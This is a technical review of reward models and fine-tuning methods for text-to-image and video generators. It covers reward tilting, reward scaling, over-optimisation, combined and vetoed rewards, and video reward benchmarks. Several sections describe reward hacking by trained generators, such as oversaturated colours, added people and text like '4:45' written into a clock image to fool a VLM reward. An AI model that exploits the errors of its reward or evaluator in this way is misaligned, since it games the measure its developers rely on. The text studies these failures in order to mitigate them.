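The covariance points from endings with low rewards toward those with high rewards. For a weak tilt by q, the weighted average m_λ also moves by λ times this covariance. One full round of DiffusionNFT is therefore roughly a tilt of strength 2/b, if 2/b is small. The next round starts from the new generator, so the tilts accumulate unless something keeps the network close to the original. The gradient of Advantage Weighted Matching initially points in the same direction, with A in place of q.

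In Huang and colleagues' experiments with prompt likelihood, BAGEL gained more from Advantage Weighted Matching than from Flow-GRPO, perhaps partly because Advantage Weighted Matching has a less noisy training target.

Fine-tuning can also aim for the exact tilt. Jiao and colleagues propose weighting the ordinary denoising loss by exp(λr)/Z(c), which is equivalent to training on tilted data. At a large λ, a few images get nearly all the weight. Meta Flow Maps offer another method, because the finished images they sample with little compute provide an unbiased training signal at any noisy image, including ones made from real photographs. Fine-tuning on HPSv2 across all the ImageNet classes at λ = 10, 25 and 50 steadily raised scores on HPSv2, ImageReward and PickScore.

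### What happens to the scale of the reward

Adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt changes only how much weight some of these methods give that prompt in training. Doubling every reward has different effects on different methods.

| Method | Needs reward gradients | Effect of doubling the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, Best-of-N Guidance | No | None, since only the ranking counts |
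| Soft best-of-n, Feynman–Kac steering | No | Same as doubling λ |
| Guidance through the denoised estimate | Yes | Doubles the shift at each step |
| Meta Flow Maps | Yes, in the version that works best on images | Same as doubling λ |
| Diamond Maps, as used at high resolution | Yes | Sharpens the weights on the endings but doesn't lengthen the shift |
| Backpropagation into the network | Yes | Halves the relative weight of any KL penalty |
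| Flow-GRPO, Advantage Weighted Matching | No | None, if the advantages are divided by the group's spread |
| DiffusionNFT | No | None, if the conversion to q divides by the rewards' spread |
| Loss weighted by exp(λr) | No | Same as doubling λ |

Group-relative methods still need more than a ranking, because the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards in a group affect the updates. The three dog pictures have log-likelihoods of −2.30, −0.51 and −0.11 for the tag "red hat", which give advantages of −1.39, 0.48 and 0.91. Doubling the log-likelihoods leaves these advantages unchanged, but under the exact tilt it would raise the probability of the plainly red hat from 44% to 59%.

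The natural strength of a log-likelihood disappears in the same way. If s is the group's standard deviation, maximising the advantage with a KL penalty of weight β gives a tilt of strength

λ = 1/(β·s)

treating s as fixed. This strength differs between prompts, and it rises during training if the images in a group become more alike. With β = 0.01, a lead of one standard deviation would multiply an image's odds by e¹⁰⁰ at the optimum. No real run gets there, so the actual strength depends mostly on when the developers stop.

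To keep the Bayesian strength, a developer could subtract the mean, skip the division, use the full log-likelihood without averaging over tokens, and set β = 1. But this gives the right target only for a base model that hasn't seen the prompt, so most text-to-image developers have little reason to do it. Losing the scale matters more when the condition is a measurement with known noise.

### Reusing the generator as a reward model

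Most reward models take pixels as input, but many generators work on latents, which are compressed versions of images. A decoder therefore has to turn each latent into pixels, which the reward model then encodes again. A reward model built from the generator can skip both steps and, in principle, score noisy latents too.

*DiT-Reward* starts from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. It passes a latent and the prompt through the generator's network, averages the activations of four layers over the image, and converts them to a score with a small output network. Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss and the same mixture of votes as HPSv3. The latent contains only 0.5% noise, since more would hide the picture that the reward scores, so it doesn't solve the problem of scoring images early in generation.

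| Percentage accuracy | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no preference training | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 |
| DiT-Reward, generator frozen | 57.5 | 60.9 | 78.0 | 72.3 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 65.1 | 85.4 | 76.9 |
| DiT-Reward, fully trained | 67.0 | 66.7 | 85.6 | 77.6 |

The fully trained model scores slightly higher than HPSv3 on every test set. Its lead on Pick-a-Pic depends on the test setup, because Ma and colleagues reported 72.8% for HPSv3 there. With the generator frozen, the model scores no better than plain CLIP on two of the four sets. The generator's features evidently help, but much of the accuracy comes from retraining them.

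Scoring a latent directly takes 54 milliseconds, compared with 89 for HPSv3 and 154 for DiT-Reward on pixels. This saves relatively little time during reinforcement learning because generating the images takes much more computation than scoring them. The team generated each training image in 10 steps with classifier-free guidance, which normally takes 20 passes through a network of the same size, and scoring adds about one more pass.

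The choice of reward made more difference than the speed. The team ran Flow-GRPO once with DiT-Reward and once with HPSv3, using groups of 16 images and β = 0.01. GPT-5's scores for the images, averaged over 18 checkpoints, were 7.41 out of 10 with DiT-Reward and 7.18 with HPSv3. The original generator had scored 7.29, so by this measure HPSv3 training made the images slightly worse on average. Gemini 3 Flash also scored DiT-Reward higher, at 7.02 against 6.61, but rated both above the original's 6.53. DiT-Reward did better on realism and detail, while HPSv3 did slightly better on prompt match. Both runs eventually over-optimised their rewards.

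Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *GenRM-Flow*, need no output network at all. They solve the tilt formula for the reward:

r(x,c) = (1/λ)·log [p_λ(x|c) / p(x|c)] + constant

If preference training has turned the base model into something close to p_λ, comparing the two generators reveals the reward. Their exact probabilities are hard to compute, so the method compares how well they predict the velocity ε − x for a noisy copy of the sample:

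reward ∝ error of the original − error of the tuned generator

Suppose the original generator has an error of 0.50 on each of two videos, and the tuned generator has errors of 0.46 and 0.51. The first video gets a score proportional to 0.04, and the second gets one proportional to −0.01. The unknown constant cancels within a group.

Fu and colleagues report that this predicts held-out preferences for videos better than VLM scorers or scoring networks attached to a generator's features. It beats the scoring networks at every noise level. The formula is still an approximation, because each error only bounds a log-probability, and the difference between two bounds can be too high or too low.

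The method can score a video at any noise level without decoding it, but during fine-tuning it does so only after the sampler finishes. It adds noise to the finished video and measures the errors on the noised version. Each noise level therefore gets its own reward, unlike in ordinary Flow-GRPO. The method doesn't estimate the value of an unfinished video, so it can't save compute by abandoning bad ones early.

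## Over-optimisation and combined rewards

Over-optimisation means that the reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stops improving or falls. Every reward has errors, but random errors alone can't cause this, because they make steering less effective but still let quality rise. When quality falls, the most likely reason is that the reward's errors are worse on the images that steering produces than on the images people voted on.

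### Errors that only waste effort

Write the reward as true quality plus an error, r = q + e. Suppose that across the base model's images, q and e are independent and Gaussian, with variances s_q² and s_e². The tilt then splits into two factors:

exp(λr) = exp(λq)·exp(λe)

Multiplying a Gaussian of variance s² by such a factor shifts its mean by λs² and does not change its variance. Tilting therefore raises average quality by λs_q² and average error by λs_e². If the variances are equal, half of any gain in the reward comes from higher quality. For the same KL divergence from the base model, this reward improves quality by a fraction s_q/√(s_q² + s_e²) of what a perfect reward would achieve, which is 71% when the variances are equal. Average quality still keeps rising as λ increases.

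The Gaussian shape isn't essential. For any reward, the slope of average quality as λ increases is

Cov(q, r) = Var(q) + Cov(q, e)

with both terms measured among the tilted images. If q and e are independent in the base model, tilting keeps them independent, the last term is zero and quality cannot fall. A fall requires the error to be larger where quality is lower, by enough to outweigh Var(q). If quality first rises and then falls, the relationship between quality and error must have changed along the way.

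As an invented example, let u be an image's colour saturation, with mean 0 and variance 1 in the base model, and let true quality be q = u − u²/4. People then prefer richer colour up to u = 2 and less saturated colour beyond that. Suppose the reward learned from their votes is r = u. This reward ranks two images in the wrong order only if their saturations add up to more than 4, which is very rare in the base model. Tilting moves the average saturation to λ.

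| Strength λ | Average reward | Average quality | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 99.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 92% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 8% |
| 4 | 4 | −0.25 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 5 | −1.50 | under 0.1% |

This reward would score almost perfectly in a test on the base model's images. But at λ = 4, all the improvement from steering is gone, and the reward ranks nearly every pair of the steered generator's images in the wrong order.

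Fine-tuning can also damage a generator for reasons unrelated to the reward. For example, Liu and colleagues note that the noise Flow-GRPO adds during sampling can degrade images. The most useful evidence about a reward's effects therefore comes from runs that use the same training algorithm with different rewards.

### What goes wrong with preference rewards

*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), which trains a preference reward on a generator's latents, reports much the same curve as the saturation example. Early in fine-tuning, the training reward rose together with PickScore, which was not used in training. Later, PickScore stalled or fell. PickScore is also a preference reward and may share some of the training reward's errors, so the real decline in quality could be larger than the scores indicate.

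Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned the small generator Janus-Pro-1B on several rewards separately. When they trained it on the preference reward HPS, the HPS and aesthetic scores rose, but scores for correct objects and prompt match fell. Shortly after 1,200 steps, the metrics began to collapse. The pictures had oversaturated colours.

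Distorted objects appeared with every reward, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To see why, the team assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one containing such a flaw. ImageReward scored the clean image higher in about two thirds of the pairs, HPS in 53%, and the LAION aesthetic score in only 42%. The HPS result is close to chance, so training on HPS does little to encourage these flaws or to remove them once they appear.

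The same experiments show that a generator can exploit a reward and still improve. Janus-Pro-1B is a weak generator, so it had plenty of room to improve. On WISE, the benchmark of prompts that need world knowledge, HPS training raised its realism score from 0.36 to 0.45 and its prompt consistency score from 0.24 to 0.30.

Ma and colleagues found less reward hacking with the newer HPSv3 than with ImageReward, PickScore or HPSv2, but training on HPSv3 can still make a generator worse at following prompts than it was before. *AutoRubric-T2I* reports that HPSv3 training lowered Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's overall score on UniGenBench++, a benchmark of prompt-following, from 64.0 to 62.6 on long prompts. The score for following a requested style fell from 91.7 to 82.7. When a prompt asked for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, the fine-tuned generator added a person.

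*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* also reports unrequested people, but its images drifted toward an animated style, whereas other preference rewards have pushed generators toward photorealism. These drifts more likely depend on the votes each reward was trained on and the network it uses than on a taste most people share, which should push generators in the same direction.

Outputs also become less varied. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists this among the standard symptoms in image generators. It can happen even with a perfect reward, because a large λ concentrates the tilted distribution on a few images.

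### What goes wrong with rewards for prompt match

When Hong, Kao and colleagues used an object detector as the reward, or a VLM fine-tuned to judge how well outputs match their prompts, the training scores rose while preference and aesthetic scores fell. The scenes became simpler and centred on the requested objects, which makes the objects easier to detect.

A search can exploit a VLM reward more directly if the VLM can read text in the image. In *Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* (2025), the reward was a VLM's answer to whether an analogue clock was showing 4:45. The search produced a clock with "4:45" written on its face, which earned a high reward even though the hands were in the wrong place. The paper also describes adversarial images whose patterns mislead the VLM without showing what the prompt asks for. It reports that splitting the question into simpler ones and adding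 up the answers was more robust in practice, but gives no measurements.

The same trick should work on prompt likelihood. An image with the whole prompt written across it would make the prompt very easy to predict, at least for a VLM that tends to transcribe visible text. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report this. Group-relative training can only reinforce what the generator already produces occasionally, and few ordinary samples contain their own prompt. This is more likely to happen with advertising posters, because their prompts already call for lettering.

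Rewards based on fixed rules can fail outside the cases the rules cover. In *Getting Space Right*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained generators on benchmark scoring rules for spatial relations. Accuracy kept improving on prompts like those used in training, but on other benchmarks it eventually fell below that of the original generator. They blame scoring rules that fail when one object hides another, and training prompts that combine many requirements before the generator has learned the basic ones. This decline isn't inevitable, since the generator that Huang and colleagues trained on the GenEval score improved slightly on other benchmarks.

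The table lists the main failures and how well the evidence supports each one. "Measured" means a score fell, although AI models produced most of those scores.

| Failure | Reward | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out preference score stalls or falls | Preference reward on latents | Measured |
| Requested content goes missing | HPS, PickScore, Arena's preference reward | Measured |
| Requested style gives way to another | HPSv3 | Measured |
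| Photorealism where the prompt asks for another style | Arena's preference reward with checklists | Recurring in an audit of 205 failures |
| Garbled text that nobody asked for | Arena's preference reward with checklists | Recurring in the same audit |
| Oversaturated colour | HPS | Seen in images |
| Unrequested people | HPSv3, preference reward on latents | Seen in images |
| Less variety | Many rewards | Described in a survey, and expected from theory |
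| Plainer, less attractive pictures | Object detector, VLM trained to judge match | Measured (simpler scenes seen in images) |
| Extra objects that clutter the scene | Preference reward plus a checklist | Seen in images |
| The answer written into the picture | VLM's answer to a question | One published example |
| Adversarial patterns | VLM's answer to a question | Reported without a count |
| The prompt written into the picture | Prompt likelihood | Suspected only |

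Clutter seems less likely with a true likelihood than with a checklist, which counts only the requested things that are present and so does not penalise extra objects. A likelihood spreads probability over all possible descriptions, so each extra object makes a short prompt a less probable description of the picture.

### Keeping the generator close to where it started

A KL penalty limits how far steering moves the generator but doesn't make the reward more accurate. In the saturation example, the divergence at strength λ is λ²/2. Quality peaks at a divergence of 2 and is back at its starting level by 8. A suitable penalty would hold the generator near the peak, but the peak can't be located from the reward. Finding it takes fresh human votes or some other measure that training hasn't used.

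Liu and colleagues credit DPOK, an early policy-gradient method from 2023, with adding a KL penalty to preserve image quality and variety. In practice the penalty is often weak. In the *AutoRubric-T2I* experiments, training with HPSv3 damaged style despite a KL weight of 0.01. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists alternatives, such as other measures of divergence and a penalty that anchors the generator's style.

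Part of the problem may be that some fine-tuning methods aim for the same score on every prompt. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) sampled 50 images for each of 20 prompts, scored them with Ba and colleagues' ICT reward, and found that the highest attainable score differed between prompts. If good images for a prompt can't reach the target score, the only way to keep raising the reward is to exploit its errors. Group-relative methods avoid this particular problem because they compare images for the same prompt.

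When the scores in a group of images are nearly identical, training on them can produce large updates, a problem *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls an illusory advantage. It replaces the scores with win rates, which *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) describes as the share of pairwise comparisons that each image wins within its group. This prevents a large score gap from dominating the update. But if every comparison must have a winner, a near-tie can still become a clear ranking.

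### Adding a second reward

A second reward helps if its mistakes differ from the first one's, because exploiting the mistakes of only one is then not enough to score well. In Hong, Kao and colleagues' experiments, training on HPS and the object detector together gave steadier and more moderate improvements than training on either alone. The colours still became oversaturated, because the detector did not penalise oversaturation and so did not offset that error in HPS.

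The team then built a reward for the flaws the other rewards missed. They asked a VLM whether an image contained unrealistic artefacts and used its probability of answering "no" as the reward, after automatically refining the question's wording on about 200 labelled images. This reward identified the clean image in 80% of their test pairs. Adding it to HPS raised realism on WISE from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55.

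Adding the two rewards directly can leave one with almost no influence. If preference scores in a batch vary by about 1 point and checklist scores by about 0.05, the preference reward accounts for nearly all the variation in the sum. *Multi-GRPO* (2025) therefore normalises each reward's advantages before adding them.

*CANDOR* (2026) points out that Flow-GRPO's implementation normalises scores by the standard deviation of the whole batch, although the usual formula uses the group's. With the batch-wide value, a group with nearly equal scores produces small updates, as it should.

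### The Arena study

In October 2026, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* tested such a combination on two strong open generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4. Most of the team works at Arena, which runs a leaderboard where users vote between images without knowing which generator made them. The preference reward is based on five million votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026, on images from more than 100 generators. The team trained the two generators with DiffusionNFT on 10,000 prompts.

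Training on the preference reward alone led to clear over-optimisation. The reward kept rising while overall quality levelled off and then declined. The trained generator won fewer than half of its comparisons with the original FLUX.2-dev on faithfulness to the prompt, and its share fell as training went on. Its aesthetic win rate stayed at or above 50%. Training on PickScore led to the same loss of faithfulness.

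The second reward, faithfulness, measures how much of the requested content appears in the output. Gemini 3 Pro turned each prompt into about 18 yes-or-no questions, arranged so that, for example, a question about a hat's colour depends on whether there is a hat. During training, the VLM Qwen3.6-27B answered them, and the reward was the share of "yes" answers.

This is a rubric reward, so it checks the condition c coarsely and is not a log-likelihood. Suppose the VLM gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 for 17 of 18 questions about one image and 0.01 for the last, while for another image it gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 every time. If each question is scored by its more probable answer, the first image scores 17/18 and the second scores 1. But if the answers are independent, the log-probability of 18 "yes" answers is −4.8 for the first image and −9.2 for the second, which ranks the first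 image higher. Even that sum would be the log-likelihood of a set of answers, not of the prompt's own wording.

Together, the two rewards encouraged the generator to overdo requests. One prompt asked for toys that appeared only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, but the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table, presumably because a solid horse is easier to recognise.

### Gates and vetoes

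The third reward, the constraint reward, also uses yes-or-no questions, this time to check that the picture contains nothing unwanted. Some prompts allow extra detail. A picture of a "cat in red moccasins" can have a background, but a picture of a spaceship "with no background" can't. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore labelled each training prompt strict, neutral or open, and the constraint reward applied only to the strict ones, about 31% of the total. Two authors labelled 400 prompts and agreed with Gemini's strict-or-not decision 89.5% of the time.

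The team standardised the three rewards over each batch, weighted them equally and trained a first model. They then examined 205 of its failures and found garbled text and photorealistic drift. A VLM can spot garbled text in a single image, but drift is harder to judge that way, so the VLM compared each picture with one from the original generator for the same prompt and chose the more photographic of the two.

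A second training run used these detectors as vetoes. If z is an image's standardised preference score and a detector finds a relevant fault, the rule replaces z with

min(z, 0)

The veto caps an image's preference score at 0 if the detector finds garbled lettering, so a score of 2 drops to 0 and a score of −1 stays at −1. Images that pass the detector get no bonus, because the generator could exploit one. With such a bonus in place of the veto, the win rate over the original generator was 52.6%, compared with 63.5% with the veto.

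Finally, they averaged the weights of the first and second models. The table shows win rates over the original FLUX.2-dev. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 judged outputs for 1,000 prompts from Arena, and the last column uses 791 prompts from a public benchmark.

| Training | Gemini | GPT-5.4 | Public prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7 | 41.7 | 52.7 |
| Faithfulness only | 36.6 | 36.7 | 33.6 |
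| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9 | 55.7 | 55.6 |
| With constraints on every prompt | 60.5 | 55.6 | 49.9 |
| With constraints on strict prompts only | 64.2 | 56.1 | 56.3 |
| With gated constraints and vetoes | 63.5 | 56.7 | 56.3 |
| Average of the last two models | 66.0 | 57.2 | 60.1 |

Combining preference and faithfulness rewards beats using either one alone in every column, so the central result is solid. The evidence for the refinements is weaker, because under GPT-5.4 the four models with constraints are within two points of each other and the 95% intervals are about ±2 points. Gating looks more useful when PickScore is the preference reward, raising the figure under GPT-5.4 from 49.9% to 61.1%.

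The vetoes barely changed the overall win rate, but they changed the reasons for winning. Clean lettering accounted for 9% of the second model's wins, up from 3% for the first, and prompt-following for 16%, up from 9%. The two models lost clearly to the original on 204 and 234 prompts, with only 92 prompts in common. This small overlap probably explains why averaging the two models worked better than averaging two checkpoints from one run (66.0% against 64.4% under Gemini).

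Training the preference reward on more votes helps unevenly. With Gemini as the judge, increasing the votes from about 100,000 to 500,000 raised the win rate by only 0.4 points. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the final model trained with PickScore did better than the one trained with Arena's own reward (62.3% against 57.2%). Training on five million votes may have improved qualities that count more in Gemini's judgments than in GPT-5.4's.

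### How far to trust the win rates

Each configuration used a single random seed, so the published intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for variation between runs. A gap of two or three points between rows could therefore be due to chance.

They also saved five checkpoints per run and reported the best one, which they chose with Gemini on the same 1,000 prompts used for the headline figures. If all five were equally good and their errors independent, picking the highest would inflate a win rate by about 1.5 points. The baselines had the same advantage, so this affects comparisons between rows less than it affects how far each win rate is from 50%. They did not use the public prompts to choose checkpoints, and most of the ordering holds on those prompts, with smaller gains. The exception is that applying the constraint reward to every prompt did worse than leaving it out.

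The live leaderboard provides a more independent check, because people cast the votes.

| Generator | Original | First model | Averaged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 1133 ± 14 | 1190 | 1202 ± 13 |
| Ideogram-4 | 1204 ± 4 | 1224 ± 13 | not trained |

FLUX.2-dev's total gain of 69 points means winning about 60% of direct comparisons, and Ideogram-4's gain of 20 points means winning about 53%. If the margins are independent 95% ranges, FLUX.2-dev's gain is roughly 50 to 88 points and Ideogram-4's is roughly 6 to 33. Both improvements look real, though Ideogram-4's could be very small.

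These votes test a narrower claim than the table of win rates does. The team didn't enter a preference-only model on the leaderboard, so the votes confirm that the full recipe improves two generators, but not that each part of it is necessary. The voters and the kinds of prompts they write also come from the platform that supplied the training data. A similar gain among, say, professional illustrators would be a stronger result.

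Results also depend on the generator. After preference-only training with Arena's reward, Ideogram-4 had a win rate of 26.6% over the original model under Gemini, compared with 50.7% for FLUX.2-dev. Adding faithfulness raised Ideogram-4's win rate to 40.1%, and gated constraints raised it to 55.3%. All the Ideogram-4 runs also included a reward for rendering requested text correctly, because training tended to damage the accurate lettering the model is known for.

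### Learning the rubric from votes

Arena's checklists come from the prompt, and people had no say in how much each question counts. *AutoRubric-T2I* instead learns a fixed list of questions from human choices. A VLM answers whether an image satisfies each rule, and the reward is a weighted sum of the probabilities of "yes":

r(x,c) = Σ w_j · p(yes | x, c, rule j)

The method starts with 256 pairs of images and their votes. Gemini 3 Flash explains the votes and turns its explanations into candidate rules. The method then fits a Bradley–Terry model to weight the rules, with a penalty on the total size of the weights that sets most of them to zero. It keeps the 20 rules with the largest positive weights, finds pairs that these rules rank wrongly, prompts Gemini for the missing rule, and repeats the process for ten rounds. This takes two to four hours on four GPUs.

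The resulting reward is partly a human preference reward and partly a conditional-likelihood reward. Each term is a conditional probability, as in VQAScore, but votes determine which terms count and by how much. It also has the main weakness of both kinds, since it can't measure a quality that no rule covers or that the VLM can't recognise. Scoring takes a lot of compute, at 20 VLM passes per image.

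On preference pairs from MMRB2, a benchmark that neither reward was trained on, the learned rules with Qwen3-VL-8B as judge agreed with people 62.5% of the time, compared with 59.4% for HPSv3. On HPSv3's own test set, HPSv3 did better, with 74.0% agreement compared with 63.9%. The figure of 256 votes slightly understates what the method needed, because it also used an existing reward model to help select the pairs and a separate set of votes to choose the best round.

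The table shows the results of fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on each reward with Flow-GRPO. AutoRule, an earlier method, extracts rules in a similar way but weights them equally.

| Reward | TIIF-Bench, short | TIIF-Bench, long | UniGenBench++, short | UniGenBench++, long | Style (UniGenBench++, long) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 65.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 | 91.7 |
| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 62.6 | 82.7 |
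| AutoRule | 69.1 | 67.2 | 62.1 | 66.3 | 91.4 |
| *AutoRubric-T2I* | 71.6 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 66.9 | 90.7 |

Both sets of rules avoid nearly all of the damage to style. Most of the advantage over HPSv3 seems to come from asking explicit questions at all, since equal weights already provide it on three of the four benchmark scores. Learning and weighting the rules adds 0.6 to 2.5 points.

People also preferred the result. Thirty annotators chose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts, and they picked the one from *AutoRubric-T2I* 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The published interval of about four points either way matches what 600 independent votes would give. But there were only 20 prompts, and all 30 annotators judged the same four images for each, so the votes are not independent tests of the generator and the true uncertainty is considerably larger.

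### Preference and likelihood together

No published study appears to have combined a preference reward with a VLM's log-likelihood of the prompt. Liu et al. and Huang et al. used prompt likelihood alone. *From Sparse to Dense* (2026) comes close, but it combines HPSv3 with CLIP similarity, which isn't a log-likelihood. It reports that both scores improved. Since both were also training rewards, these gains don't rule out over-optimisation.

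In theory the two fit together neatly. For a base model that hasn't used the prompt, write r for the preference reward and include the log-likelihood at its natural strength of 1. The target is then

p(x)·p(c|x)·exp(λr(x,c)) ∝ p(x|c)·exp(λr(x,c))

This is the correct conditional distribution, tilted toward what people like. Only the preference reward needs a strength chosen by hand. For the three dog pictures and the tag "red hat", the probabilities at λ = 1 are 0.36 for the handsome portrait with the barely visible hat, 0.47 for the ordinary snapshot and 0.17 for the badly lit picture with the plainly red hat. The snapshot becomes the most likely result, although neither reward ranks it first.

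A text-to-image generator has already used the prompt, so developers would have to choose the strengths of both rewards. In a loose sense they already do, because classifier-free guidance amplifies the generator's own implicit log p(c|x). For example, the Arena team sampled FLUX.2-dev with a guidance scale of 4 while training it on preferences. Adding a likelihood from a separate VLM, whose errors might differ from the generator's, is untested.

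HPSv3 is a good reward to combine with a VLM likelihood in such a test, because Su and colleagues found that its visual understanding is worse than that of the VLM they treat as its base. A likelihood from a VLM without preference training could supply some of the missing understanding. It would help less with mistakes that both models make, such as miscounting.

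## Rewards for video

Unlike a reward for images, a reward for video has to score how objects move, whether events happen in the right order, and whether a face or a room stays the same from frame to frame. Each sample is also much larger. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on five-second clips of 81 frames. The models received between 6 and 48 of those frames, so they could miss flaws that appeared only in the others. Votes also take longer to collect, because an annotator has to watch two clips instead of glancing at two pictures.

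### Separate scores for appearance, motion and prompt match

In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward called VideoReward on 182,000 pairs of videos. They used 12 generators to produce 108,000 videos from 16,000 prompts. Professional annotators judged each pair separately on visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt, and could declare a tie on any of them. VideoReward gives a score for each of the three, and developers can weight the scores as they like. Many later studies compare their own rewards with VideoReward.

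VideoReward also computes two of these scores without the prompt. In its VLM, Qwen2-VL-2B, each token can use only the tokens before it. The visual and motion scores come from two marker tokens placed after the video and before the prompt, so they are pure appearance terms a(x) that cannot depend on the prompt. The third marker follows the prompt, so its score can depend on both the video and the prompt.

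To handle ties, the team extended the Bradley–Terry model with a constant θ, which they set to 5:

P(A wins) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + θ·exp(r_B))

The chance that B wins has the same form, and a tie takes the remaining probability. If the scores are equal, each video wins with probability 1/6 and the pair ties with probability 2/3. If one video scores 2 points higher, it wins 60% of the time, loses 3% and ties 38%. The ordinary model often gave the two videos in a tied pair very different scores, while this version gives most tied pairs similar scores.

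Li and colleagues tested VideoReward on VideoGen-RewardBench, a benchmark of 26,500 video pairs from the team that developed VideoReward. Excluding ties, VideoReward agreed with people on 73.2% of the pairs. Li and colleagues were right more often, 77.4% of the time, when they ignored the videos and picked whichever of the two generators usually beat the other. A reward can therefore do well on this benchmark by recognising generators, which does not help with steering, where all the candidates come from one generator.

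General-purpose video rewards can also miss qualities specific to a style. The survey *Video Generation Models* (2026) describes AnimeReward, which uses separate VLMs for different qualities of anime because general video rewards failed to capture its stylisation and character consistency.

### Labels that annotators agree on

Two clips of similar quality are hard to compare. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had five annotators mark single videos as pass or fail and also compare pairs. The annotators agreed 77% of the time on single videos but only 55% of the time on pairs. Part of this gap exists because pass-or-fail labels are easier to match by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.49 for single videos and 0.35 for pairs.

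The team then collected pass-or-fail labels for 250,000 videos, covering deformed subjects, implausible physics and prompt match. They paired passing videos with failing ones, even when the prompts differed. If the pairs are random, the best Bradley–Terry score is

r(x,c) = log [P(pass|x,c) / P(fail|x,c)] + constant

with one constant for the whole dataset instead of one for each prompt. This makes scores more comparable across prompts, though it also lets the network learn which prompts are difficult. Videos of gymnasts probably fail more often than videos of lakes, so the network can lower its loss by giving every gymnast a low score. That shortcut does no harm when the candidates share a prompt. In the team's tests, pairing across prompts was about as accurate as pairing within them (79.5% against 79.2% for deformity and physics, on videos from outside generators), and it could use prompts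 that had only one video.

The full reward reached 80.1% accuracy on deformity and physics for videos from outside generators, compared with 71.6% for VideoReward. Prompt match transferred less well, with accuracy falling from 79.0% on in-house videos to 60.3% on outside ones, about the same as the older scorer VideoPhy.

Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Human Sense*, tried to correct noisy ratings. Their dataset has 8,799 videos, each rated by four people on nine qualities. They counted a sample as reliable if all four ratings agreed, or if only one differed, by no more than one point. By this standard, 29% of the samples for actions and 43% for motion effects were unreliable. The team trained a scorer on the reliable samples and used it to relabel the others.

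Their final reward predicts a distribution of scores, which they present as a way to capture the uncertainty in human preferences. The training loss includes the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. But the target for each video is a single relabelled score, and the relabelling has already removed any disagreement between people. The distance to a single score is smallest when the prediction has no spread, so the network can't learn from this loss how divided people are.

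The method raised accuracy over training on the raw ratings, from 80.3% to 83.3% for actions and from 86.4% to 87.9% for motion effects, excluding ties. These percentages are consistent with a test of 66 pairs, which would make the gains two pairs and one pair. The small generator Wan2.1 averaged 69.6 on seven automated measures when fine-tuned with the repaired reward, and 68.2 with the raw one.

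### Rubrics for video

Asking a VLM for a score directly works poorly because it rates almost everything highly. In *RewardVerse*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-VL-7B rate 240 videos from 1 to 5. Its ratings averaged 4.75, while people's averaged 3.65.

Their own model first writes a rubric of weighted criteria from the prompt and the quality to be judged. It hasn't seen the video yet, so it can't make the criteria more lenient for a bad one. It then scores the video on each criterion by averaging the digits 1 to 5, weighted by the probability it gives each digit. If "4" has a probability of 0.6 and "5" has 0.4, the score is 4.4. The reward is the average of these scores, weighted as the rubric specifies.

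Before any training, adding a rubric to this digit-averaging method nearly doubled the spread of the scores, but accuracy on pairs fell from 79.5% to 75.4%. Rubrics helped once the team trained the model with them, using just 480 pairs, 30 for each of 16 qualities. The trained model's scores had an average correlation of 0.53 with human ratings, compared with 0.44 for a model trained on the same pairs without rubrics.

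On the ten qualities that all the tested rewards cover, the correlation was 0.55, against 0.38 for VideoReward. VideoReward did much better on VideoGen-RewardBench, scoring 75.6% against 66.0% for visual quality and 72.2% against 62.3% for prompt match. It has an advantage there because its training data came from the team that built the benchmark. Still, these results are impressive for a reward that used 480 pairs.

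### Changing one property at a time

Two independently generated videos differ in many ways at once, so ordinary votes between them don't show which properties a reward can detect. Li and colleagues therefore built IsoVRBench from controlled alterations. Each of its 8,000 pairs contains a video and an altered copy, with 1,000 pairs for each of eight alterations, and the unaltered video always counts as better. They had people judge 45 pairs of each kind to check that the changes were visible.

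The table gives percentage accuracy, with ties counted as errors. "Best reward" is the highest score among nine reward models, so it can come from a different model in each row.

| Alteration | VideoReward | Best reward | GPT-4.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip cut into six segments and reordered | 60.8 | 60.8 | 58.9 | 100 |
| Frames held so that motion stutters | 71.6 | 71.6 | 64.7 | 93 |
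| Motion regenerated between fixed frames | 84.7 | 84.7 | 57.5 | 100 |
| One attribute of the prompt changed | 74.1 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 98 |
| 8 denoising steps instead of 50 | 78.5 | 80.5 | 77.1 | 84 |
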